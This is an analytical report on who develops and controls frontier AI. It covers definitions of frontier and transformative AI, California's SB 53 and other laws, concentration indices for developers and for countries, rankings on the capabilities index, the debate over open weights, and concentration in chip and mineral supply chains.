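# Who develops and controls frontier AI, and how that shapes priorities for transformative AI

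## What transformative AI is and how its key actors are identified

A small number of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Other parties also have some power over how AI develops. Chip makers supply the processors, cloud companies rent out data centres, investors pay for both, and governments can restrict, fund or direct much of the work. These companies, investors and governments have used some of their power, but some of it exists only on paper, in a charter, contract or statute. Researchers in AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that shape AI, try to work out who holds which kind of power because this affects which problems they think are most worth working on.

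### Transformative AI, frontier AI and longtermism

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), by Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, collects six other definitions. The most exact refers to software that, if used wherever it is profitable, would make the world economy grow ten times faster, at about 30% a year instead of about 3%. A much looser definition covers any AI that could bring practically irreversible change to most important aspects of life, and keeps the label "radically transformative" for change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Transformative AI may already exist under the looser definition, but it clearly does not under the most exact one.

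These definitions are hard for a regulator to use because they describe effects on society. As Maas points out, observers may be able to confirm such effects only after people have used the systems widely for some time. An official deciding which company to inspect this year needs criteria to check when a developer trains or releases a model.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, comes closer to that. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in this sense, for the most capable foundation models. Developers train foundation models on large amounts of data, and the models can power many different applications. "Most capable" is hard to make precise, and Maas found three approaches to defining it.

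Some writers identify frontier models by training compute, the amount of processing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, but it is only a proxy for what a model can do, and writers disagree about the threshold. One proposal in Maas's collection sets it at 10^26 FLOP. Another sets it fifty times lower, at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within a factor of ten of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.

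Other writers define a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the best existing models. This definition automatically keeps up with progress, but the list of frontier models needs constant revision. It also excludes any model that has fallen behind the leaders, even if that model can still do serious harm. A definition based on dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design chemical weapons or evade human control, avoids this problem and is closest to what worries regulators. But it requires tests that can detect or predict those capabilities in advance, and evaluators still have to work out how to build such tests.

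Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists are interested in transformative AI largely because its effects might last. Maas's glossary defines "value lock-in" as an event after which a single set of values persists for an extremely long time, and the standard example is the use of very advanced AI. If that can happen, it matters a great deal who is in charge when it does. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an overview of the field, defines longtermist AI governance as the part of AI governance motivated by concern for AI's very long-term impacts, and notes that it overlaps heavily with work on transformative AI. The overlap is not complete, because a person can worry about transformative AI entirely for the sake of people alive today. That person would still want to know who controls it.

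These are the main actors as of late 2026. An open-weight model (second row) is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

| Group | Main actors | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in the United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Training and release of frontier models |
| Developers in China | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Zhipu AI, Xiaomi | Training and release of models, largely open-weight |
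| Technology firms | Microsoft, Amazon; Nvidia, TSMC, ASML | Cloud computing and investment; chip design, chip manufacture and the machines for it |
| States | United States, China, European Union (a bloc), California, New York; Taiwan and the Netherlands | Laws, funding and export rules; jurisdiction over TSMC and ASML |

The rows overlap. Google, for instance, trains frontier models, rents out cloud computing and designs chips of its own.

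### Key actors, key decisions, levers and pathways

In *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the research literature, Maas (2023) gives linked definitions for identifying key actors. A key actor is one whose key decisions will significantly shape what comes of advanced AI, either directly (a first-order actor) or by strongly affecting the decisions of others (a second-order actor). A key decision is a hard-to-reverse choice, or series of choices, by a key actor to use its levers in a way that directly affects whether advanced AI turns out well. A lever is a tool that a key actor can use to shape the outcome itself, the conditions under which AI develops, or the choices of other key actors. A pathway to influence is a tool that anyone else, whether or not they are a key actor, can use to persuade, induce or require a key actor to make a particular decision.

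California, for example, is a second-order actor. It trains no frontier models and can only affect outcomes through the choices of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which are first-order actors because they decide what to train and release. Maas put the state on his 2023 list because its rules could have significant effects outside its borders.

The state's lever was legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models, in September 2024. FastDemocracy's legislative record *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) shows that SB 53, the successor bill, became law on 29 September 2025. In Maas's terms, that enactment was the key decision.

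Universities were one source of influence on California's AI legislation. In the month of his veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to prepare the study that became the California Report. The final text, by Bommasani and colleagues, appeared in June 2025. It took no position on any bill but set out principles, including more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers and third-party evaluation. Legislators then drew on the report, and an analysis for a California Assembly committee describes amendments that adopted further recommendations from it. These would require developers to state in their safety protocols which capability levels they regarded as thresholds, and to disclose when a model exceeded them.

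Business groups also had a way to influence the bill, and outsiders on both sides got something they wanted. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade organisations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. According to a later California Assembly analysis, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.

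The example also doesn't quite fit the definitions. SB 53 is "hard to reverse" only in a loose sense, because a legislature can repeal a statute, though repeal becomes harder once companies have built procedures around the law and other states have copied it. A key decision must affect outcomes *directly*, but second-order actors by definition work through somebody else. The definitions are somewhat circular too, since Maas identifies key actors by their key decisions and key decisions by the key actors who make them. The terms probably work better as a checklist for describing a case than as a test for deciding who counts as a key actor. California has used its lever, but whether developers now behave differently depends on the duties in the law and how the state enforces them.

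### Counting projects, listing actors, drawing legal lines

Before any government had written such a law, researchers tried to identify the important developers by counting projects that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains as people do. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to find every active project and describe it in terms that matter for policy. Baum searched journals, conference proceedings, websites and press articles, and found 45 projects in 30 countries. The three largest were DeepMind, a London company that Google owns; OpenAI, then a nonprofit; and the Human Brain Project, an academic effort in Lausanne. The six projects in China were all small, but some belonged to large organisations with the resources to scale quickly,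 according to a summary from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), where Baum works.

Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the exercise with a wider search and found 72 projects in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from better searching. When they applied the new methods to 2017, they found 70 projects in 36 countries, so the first survey had missed about a third of the field. Of those 70, 57 were still active in 2020, and there were 15 new ones. More than 13 projects may have ended, because the criteria for "active" were loose enough that a project that had publicly disbanded in 2019 still counted for 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues treat 72 as a lower bound because they relied on public information and searched mostly in English.

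A more basic problem is that these surveys select projects by their declared aims. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless the project explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. They did so because deep learning had grown too large to survey project by project and would have far outnumbered everything else. But today's frontier models came out of deep learning on a very large scale. OpenAI and DeepMind made the list because they had announced the goal. A company doing the same work without mentioning AGI would have been left out, even though the list included dozens of tiny projects with no realistic route to the frontier. The largest projects had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest, and two of the four largest, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, were academic brain-research projects.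 Neither appears on Maas's list three years later.

Including so many projects made more sense given what people then believed. Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that AGI could come from anywhere with enough research talent and "modest computing resources". If that is right, policymakers need a complete count of projects. If the frontier instead requires enormous compute, most of the 72 projects were never in contention, and policymakers can learn very little from the count about who makes the decisions. The question is not entirely settled. Maas observes that if advanced AI still needs some basic scientific breakthrough, a small team without a large compute budget could suddenly produce very powerful systems, and a map of the biggest spenders would then leave that team out.

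Maas's own list covers far more kinds of actor than the surveys do. It includes developers, cloud providers, the chip supply chain down to the German company that makes lenses for ASML, governments and agencies within them, standards bodies, international organisations, civil society and the press. It is the only one of these methods that captures second-order actors. However, it doesn't show how much each actor matters. Maas acknowledges this, noting that the importance of each actor differs hugely between worldviews. He gives few numbers, and some of them are misleading. For graphics processors, the type of chip that developers use to train AI, he gives Intel 62% of the market and Nvidia 20%. Those shares fit a count of all graphics processors, including those in ordinary laptops, but Nvidia was far ahead in the chips that train frontier models.

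Legislators cannot use an unweighted list, because companies have to know whether a law applies to them. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also classify models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

SB 53 classifies AI developers by compute and revenue. According to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the obligations fall on *large* frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California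 SB 53* (2025), defines an affiliate as a person who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controller with it. DeepMind's revenue is therefore counted together with the rest of Google's. A minority investor without control presumably would not count as an affiliate, however much it had invested. A well-funded start-up with a model above the compute threshold and no sales yet would be a frontier developer, but not a large one.

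Bommasani and colleagues reported in June 2025 that policymakers in New York and Illinois were considering bills that would require frontier companies to publish safety protocols and undergo annual audits. New York's bill became the RAISE Act. The version that the legislature first passed would have covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, even start-ups with no revenue. The final version instead uses a revenue threshold of $500 million, as California's law does. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026).

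These methods can give different answers for the same company, most clearly for DeepSeek. The California Report, which shaped SB 53, includes DeepSeek's R1 among its examples of frontier models as of March 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, for which its technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of training data. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. On this estimate, R1 would not have made DeepSeek a frontier developer under SB 53.

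### The 2023 list three years on

Maas warned that his review would soon become outdated, and parts of it quickly did. He named nine leading companies pursuing AGI: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Aleph Alpha, Adept, Cohere, Inflection, Keen and xAI. Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and several of his co-founders that June. Also in 2024, the German company Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models and turned to software that helps businesses and public bodies use AI. By March 2025, the California Report's examples included models from only four of the nine, counting DeepMind under Google. Because the report gave only examples, absence from it proves little about Cohere or Keen, but neither belongs in a table of the main developers in 2026.

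Maas had the right categories of company but guessed wrong about which start-ups would last. The California Report names eight companies with frontier models: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. All but DeepSeek were on his list, though he placed some of them among the "large tech companies" or Chinese laboratories rather than among the leaders. The people who left Inflection and Adept also went to companies he had listed as large technology firms that might take on a growing role in AGI research.

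Maas's 2023 list included all five American developers in the table above but only one of the five Chinese developers, Alibaba. For China, he named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, JD and two research institutes in Beijing, and ended with "etc.", so he did not claim to be complete. The newness of the missing companies doesn't fully explain their omission. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were founded in 2023, the year he published, but so was xAI, which he included, and Zhipu AI had existed since 2019. A likelier explanation is that researchers who work mainly from English-language sources learn about new Chinese companies late. The surveys of AGI projects had the same limitation, and anyone drawing up a list today should expect to have it too.

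The rest of the map has stayed much more accurate. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, TSMC and ASML were all on the list, and so was every state in the table except New York (Maas had picked out Illinois and Texas alongside California, for their early limits on biometric data). These actors change more slowly because chip factories take years to build and governments rarely disappear, whereas a rival can hire away a start-up's staff in a few weeks. On this one comparison, a list of second-order actors stays usable for at least three years, while a list of developers needs checking every year. Maas did correctly leave room for future frontier laboratories that nobody had yet heard of.

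Legal thresholds go out of date in another way. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins to train a large enough model, so nobody has to add newcomers to a list, but the compute figure that defines "large enough" becomes outdated. More companies cross a fixed threshold as compute gets cheaper, including some that legislators never had in mind, and capable models can stay below it as training gets more efficient, as R1 did. Maas describes a precedent in American export controls of the 1990s. Officials defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed and had to revise the figure six times within a decade, while the controls became steadily less effective.

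California's SB 53 has only a weak mechanism for updating which developers it covers. An earlier draft let the state's Attorney General adjust this by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to the Assembly's analysis. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that under the final law, the California Department of Technology recommends each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but the 10^26 threshold stays in force until the Legislature votes to change it.

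## How many developers can reach the frontier

Training a frontier model has cost more each year, even though computing keeps getting cheaper. The number of companies that can keep paying depends on whether revenue grows as fast as these costs. Companies that can't pay may still be able to copy what the leaders did a few months earlier.

### Why the frontier is expensive

Korinek and Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) that the cost structure of AI favours large firms. A developer pays a very large sum once to train the base model, a smaller sum each time it adapts the model to a new field, and very little each time somebody uses it. The average cost per use therefore falls as the number of users grows. The same model can also edit text, check code and plan a holiday, so the developer can spread the training cost over many industries.

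Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Over about 15 years, compute for leading models had grown by a factor of roughly 4.1 a year, while spending on it had grown by a factor of about 3.1 because chips were getting cheaper. If spending kept growing at that rate, a frontier training run would cost nearly $4 billion in 2026 and about $1 trillion in 2031. These figures are extrapolations, and Korinek and Vipra expect growth to slow eventually because no sector can outgrow the whole economy forever. But estimates of this kind usually leave out the trial runs before the final training run, so the true cost is higher.

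More recent estimates of training compute don't follow a single trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that GPT-4 (2023) took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If compute had grown 4.1 times a year since then, a leading model of mid-2025 would have needed 25 to 30 times as much. Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26, about 24 times GPT-4's figure, but its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, about three times. Epoch labels both 2025 figures speculative. If they are even roughly right, OpenAI trained the stronger model with about an eighth of the compute used for Grok 4, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute the company used on experiments beforehand.

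A simple model shows how rising costs limit the number of developers. Suppose that *n* equal developers share a market in which customers spend *M* a year. A fraction *m* of that money is left after the cost of running the models, and each developer has to spend *F* a year on training new ones. All of them can cover their costs only if

n ≤ mM / F.

If *F* triples and nothing else changes, a market that could support nine developers supports three. Customers' spending would have to triple every year to keep the number of developers constant. Korinek and Vipra make this argument in words and think rising costs increasingly push the market towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. But they also expect the market to grow, and say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

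Price competition reduces *m*, which makes the next model harder to fund. In September 2024, the best models of five companies were so similar that users comparing answers would have preferred OpenAI's to fifth-placed Meta's only about 57% of the time. Many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs, which would leave no revenue for the next model. The money then has to come from investors who expect profits later, or from a parent company's other business, such as advertising at Google or Meta. Inflection and Adept could not sustain this, and Character.ai, another start-up, made a similar deal with Google. Korinek and Vipra think an important factor in all three cases was the realisation that the market could support fewer and fewer players.

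A new developer with enough money could still reach the frontier. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked third in the same user ratings.

A newcomer also needs people who know how to train such models, which takes years to learn. Korinek and Vipra point out that researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute and strong colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to leave a market leader. Universities, which would train the next generation, are losing researchers to companies too. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022. Data has also become harder to get. Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms, while many websites now block the programs that collect text for AI training. One survey found that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's.

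A single winner is also less likely because a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up, whereas people join a social network because their friends are on it. Developers do learn from their users' conversations, though Korinek and Vipra don't think this is the main source of improvement. They are more concerned that a developer could use its best model to speed up its own research and so extend its lead. The leader's advantage would then no longer depend mainly on how much it could spend.

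### Counting developers and countries

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). If *s_i* is the share of firm *i*, written as a fraction of the market, then

HHI = 10,000 × Σ s_i².

A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is often easier to interpret. American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800, which is equivalent to between five and six equal firms.

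*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu 2026), a working paper by an economist at the State University of New York, calculates the index for each stage of AI production. The index is highest for some steps in chipmaking and mineral refining, and much lower for models. Based on each developer's share of the frontier models released in 2025, it is about 490, equivalent to 20 equal developers. Grouping the same models by country gives 5,539, equivalent to fewer than two equal countries. On OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to models from many companies, the largest provider had 19% of usage on 20 July 2026, and the index for usage was 1,149. That calculation squares only the shares of named providers and omits the pooled remainder, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

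The developer and country figures come from different years. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American organisations 68. Those two shares give an index of about 4,040, and the other 17 models could add at most about 110. The figure of 5,539 covers January to July 2026 and rests on 23 models, which is why Akimitsu calls it provisional. A split of 16, six and one among three countries would produce that figure, and moving one model from the leading country to the second would lower it by about 340 points. Two countries clearly dominate in both years, but it is much less clear that concentration rose from 2025 to 2026.

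The definition of "frontier" matters more. A list of 164 frontier models in one year must include many that were never close to the best. Each model counts equally, so a company can raise its share by releasing more versions. An index of 490 therefore shows that many organisations can train a model good enough to be on the list, but it is weak evidence of how many could train the best one.

The usage figure probably doesn't represent AI use as a whole. People use OpenRouter partly because it lets them switch between models, so they probably spread their requests more widely than somebody who pays for a single chatbot. The figure also excludes use of ChatGPT and other developers' own apps. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, and it would be surprising if their share of AI use worldwide were close to that. Akimitsu accepts that the figure is a snapshot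 from one platform.

Korinek and Vipra's figures for spending in 2023 give a very different picture. OpenAI took 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft 30%, and both relied on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Google took 7%. Ignoring the smaller providers, the index is about 2,500 if OpenAI and Microsoft count as separate firms and about 4,800 if they count as one. These figures are old, but they show how much the index depends on which companies are treated as independent.

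### Who has held the lead

None of these measures shows who can build the best model. One way to find out is to count the developers that have done it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of general capability. Epoch AI designed it so that people could compare models released years apart.

In Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, 18 models took the top score in turn, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This counts only the best model when a developer released several on the same day. OpenAI made 13 of the 18, Anthropic three and Google two. Epoch doesn't turn these records into an HHI, but the calculation is short:

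10,000 × (13² + 3² + 2²) / 18² ≈ 5,620.

That is equivalent to having fewer than two developers of equal standing. Counting same-day releases separately gives 23 records, 18 of them OpenAI's, and an index of about 6,370. The table predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September. One more record for OpenAI would raise the first figure to about 5,790.

The table below compares this result with Akimitsu's three figures.

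| What is counted | Period | HHI | Equivalent number of equal-sized participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Released models, by country | January to July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| OpenRouter usage, by provider | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Capabilities Index records, by developer | March 2023 to September 2026 | about 5,620 | 1.8 |

The record count favors developers that release models often. The lead passed to a new model 17 times, but on eight of those occasions one OpenAI model replaced another. Measuring time in the lead avoids this problem and gives a similar answer, since OpenAI's models held the top score for about 80% of the days between GPT-4's release and the date of the table. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months.

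Many of the records are also uncertain because the margins are small. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and the previous leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7, but the 90% confidence interval for each spans about six points. Scores change, too, when Epoch updates its data. In an earlier Epoch table, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, enough to lead for two weeks in early 2026. In the September version, its score is 154.6 and it never led. An update next year could easily give Google or Anthropic another record, but only a very large revision would remove OpenAI's majority.

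A developer can also be close behind without ever setting a record. The next table lists the best model from each of the nine highest-scoring developers in Epoch AI's September data. The last column shows how long before that model's release another developer first reached the same score. A zero means the model set a record.

| Developer | Best model (2026) | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
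| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (June) | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 161.7 | 0 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (July) | 157.3 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash (August) | 157.1 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max (August) | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 (August) | 156.2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813 (August) | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 (August) | 155.2 | 6 |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5.2 (June) | 152.0 | 7 |

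On this evidence, two developers were at the frontier in the late summer of 2026 and six more were about half a year behind. The order within the six means little, because their confidence intervals overlap. Google's position may be misleading, since its best entry came from its smaller Flash line and it had released no new Pro model since February. The gaps are much larger further down the ranking. The best entry from Mistral, a French company, scored 142.5 in April 2026, a level OpenAI had reached 16 months earlier.

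The question of how many developers can reach the frontier has at least two reasonable answers. The relevant number is probably two or three if the concern is that one company might gain a decisive advantage from being first. It is at least eight if the concern is that many companies will soon be able to build a model with some dangerous ability, and that number will grow in the years after the first such model is built.

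### How other developers follow

Matching a frontier result costs less than reaching it first because methods improve. *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk Anton Korinek gave in November 2024, reports tenfold annual growth in "effective" training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more processing. If processing alone grew about fourfold a year, as it has historically, better methods would account for a further factor of about 2.4. A company that waited a year and learned those methods could then match a given result with less than half the compute.

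Followers can learn the methods in several ways, the most open of which is publication. Google researchers developed and published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and every competitor has been able to use it. Before ChatGPT, most laboratories published their successful methods fairly freely. Korinek and Vipra report that competition has since led them to publish less, which makes it harder for newcomers to catch up.

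Distillation lets a follower learn from the leader's model even if the leader publishes nothing. The follower sends the stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers contain a lot of what the leader paid to discover, such as how to work through a hard problem step by step. The leader can forbid this in its terms of service and close suspicious accounts, but it can't sell answers to the public while hiding them from competitors. However, a model that learns mainly by imitation has little to learn from once it has caught up.

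Open weights help the follower the most, because it can download a finished model and adapt it without paying for the original training run. But it usually doesn't get the training data or the code, so it may not be able to build the next version from scratch.

Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, between six and seven months after Grok 4, and it scored slightly higher. Epoch AI estimates Kimi K2.5's training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-4's and roughly one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but even if it were several times too high, the difference would still be large. The estimates can't show how much of the saving came from other companies' published work, from distillation or from Moonshot's own ideas.

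Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been on average four months behind the best closed ones, with a gap of 8 points on the Capabilities Index. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points would take seven months. But progress was faster than usual just before and during this period. The top score rose by 11 points between October 2025 and April 2026, a rate of about 21 a year, and at that rate 8 points takes between four and five months. The gap in capability can therefore grow when the leaders speed up, even if the lag in time stays the same.

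Moonshot released Kimi K3, another open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. It scored 157.3, about 5 points below Claude Fable 5. The first closed model to score higher than Kimi K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. By Epoch AI's central estimates, only OpenAI and Anthropic had released higher-scoring models by 1 September.

The lag between open models and the leaders shows no clear trend towards zero. By the same method, DeepSeek's R1 was only five weeks behind in January 2025, when it passed a level that OpenAI's o1 had first reached in December. A year later, Kimi K2.5 was almost six months behind. The lag depends heavily on when the leaders release models, and an index made of well-known benchmarks may overstate the performance of models whose developers trained them with those benchmarks in mind. A few months seems a fair summary of the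 lag for 2026.

### The dispute over open weights

The economic case for open weights is strong. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, and one person's use doesn't reduce anyone else's, so a price of zero gives users the greatest total benefit, as Korinek and Vipra explain. Open weights also let other companies build on the model and researchers study it, and they prevent a dominant developer from charging much for a model that is only slightly better. Korinek and Vipra recommend encouraging open development to limit concentration, subject to safety.

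In the United States, the argument is also about competition with China. The strongest models that Epoch lists as open-weight are Chinese. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0, while Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 142.4. A 2026 industry letter links open weights to American leadership in its title, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. People who worry about foreign companies and governments building on Chinese models have a reason to want American alternatives, even if they care little about concentration among American firms.

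The main objection to releasing weights openly is safety. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. None of that is possible after people have downloaded the weights, and a skilled user can train away the model's refusals. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra considered the risks from then-current models low for most practical purposes. They argue that if AI becomes seriously dangerous, releasing weights openly will no longer be feasible and safety should come before competition. The disagreement is therefore partly about how dangerous the best open models already are, and who should decide when a model is too dangerous to release. These questions are urgent because open models lag closed ones by four months, which leaves very little time between learning what a closed model can do and an open one doing the same.

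Open weights may also reduce concentration less than their supporters hope. People still need chips and data centres to run a large model, and Akimitsu cites Widder and colleagues, who argue that talk of openness hides how concentrated those are. A developer can also stop releasing its weights. Meta opened its first Llama models when it was well behind, and Korinek and Vipra think this was the only way it could matter in the market at the time. Its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which kept rival social networks from benefiting.

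A developer that catches up has less reason to give its work away. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's API. Alibaba has released the weights of some Qwen models but not those of the larger Qwen3-Max. If Moonshot and DeepSeek also kept their new models closed, people could still use the weights they already had. But if the frontier kept advancing by 14 points a year, those models would be further behind it after twelve months than any of the nine developers in the table above.

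## Who controls the supply of AI chips

Developers of both open and closed models need thousands of accelerators, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Making these chips requires a long chain of suppliers, and at several points in it one company has almost no competition.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs the H200, a typical accelerator, in California but has no factory to make it. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan, printing its circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits next to the processor and feeds it data. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. Other companies build the packaged chips into servers and install them in data centres.

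Akimitsu calculates the HHI for several of these steps, mostly from market figures for 2025. A dash means only a leading share is available.

| Step | Main suppliers and their home | Leading share | HHI | What they could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms, mainly American | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | Licences and updates |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, United States | 86% | – | Finished chips, or an early place in the queue |
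| EUV lithography | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | about 10,000 | New machines, spare parts and servicing |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, Taiwan | 92% (all of Taiwan) | – | Production slots |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, United States | about 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 | Memory |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | 90% | 8,100 | Packaging slots |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, United States | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | Access to installed chips |

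Some of these indices are less informative than they seem. The packaging score is 90 squared, because the calculation leaves out TSMC's small competitors. The memory score fits a market split 57, 22 and 21 percent, so a buyer who lost Samsung or Micron would still have two suppliers, but nobody could quickly replace SK Hynix.

The HHI also doesn't measure how easily buyers can switch suppliers. A chokepoint is a production step with few suppliers and no ready substitute. A cloud customer can move to another provider at some expense, but a factory that ASML refuses to supply can't expand its most advanced production and may struggle to keep its existing machines running. Grid connections are a separate bottleneck for installing chips, and no chip supplier controls them. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a connection.

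Nvidia's 86% share probably overstates how much the largest buyers depend on its chips. Google designs its own accelerators, tensor processing units (TPUs), and puts most of them in its own data centres, where a count of chip sales can easily miss them. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Google therefore needs Nvidia much less than its competitors do. But like Nvidia, it still depends on TSMC to make its chips and on suppliers of high-bandwidth memory.

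### Minerals and the cost-share result

Refined minerals are further up the supply chain, and Akimitsu measures their concentration by country. The last column gives China's share at the latest stage that has an index.

| Mineral | HHI, reserves | HHI, production | HHI, refining | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 | 48% |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | 93% |
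| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | 79% |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | 90% |
| Tungsten | 3,064 | 6,242 | – | 79% |
| Silicon metal | – | 7,590 | – | 87% |
| Gallium | – | 9,804 | – | 99% |

Far more countries have the ore than refine it. China holds 1.3% of cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt. Gallium has no mines of its own because refiners recover it from bauxite while making alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost no gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan used to produce gallium but stopped when cheaper Chinese gallium arrived. Akimitsu therefore thinks governments could undo much of this concentration by paying for new capacity. That seems right over a decade, but it offers little protection against an export ban in the near future.

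A supplier with this kind of dominance could raise its price or stop selling. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics to compare the two. Let *C* be the cost of making one unit of a product that uses a quantity *x_i* of input *i* at price *p_i*. The input's share of the cost is

θ_i = p_i x_i / C,

and a small rise in the input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to that share:

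∂ ln C / ∂ ln p_i = θ_i.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accelerator costs $10,000 to make, including $1 for gallium and $3,000 for memory. Even a tenfold rise in the gallium price would add only $9, but the manufacturer can't finish the accelerator without gallium, so the danger with such an input is losing the supply rather than paying more. Doubling the memory price would add 30% to the cost, so memory makers can do real damage just by raising prices.

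Because gallium makes up a tiny share of costs, it is also cheap to stockpile, which weakens the threat of a supply cutoff. World output in 2025 was about 909 tonnes. At an assumed $1,000 a kilogram, a year's supply would cost about $0.9 billion, a fraction of the price of one advanced chip factory.

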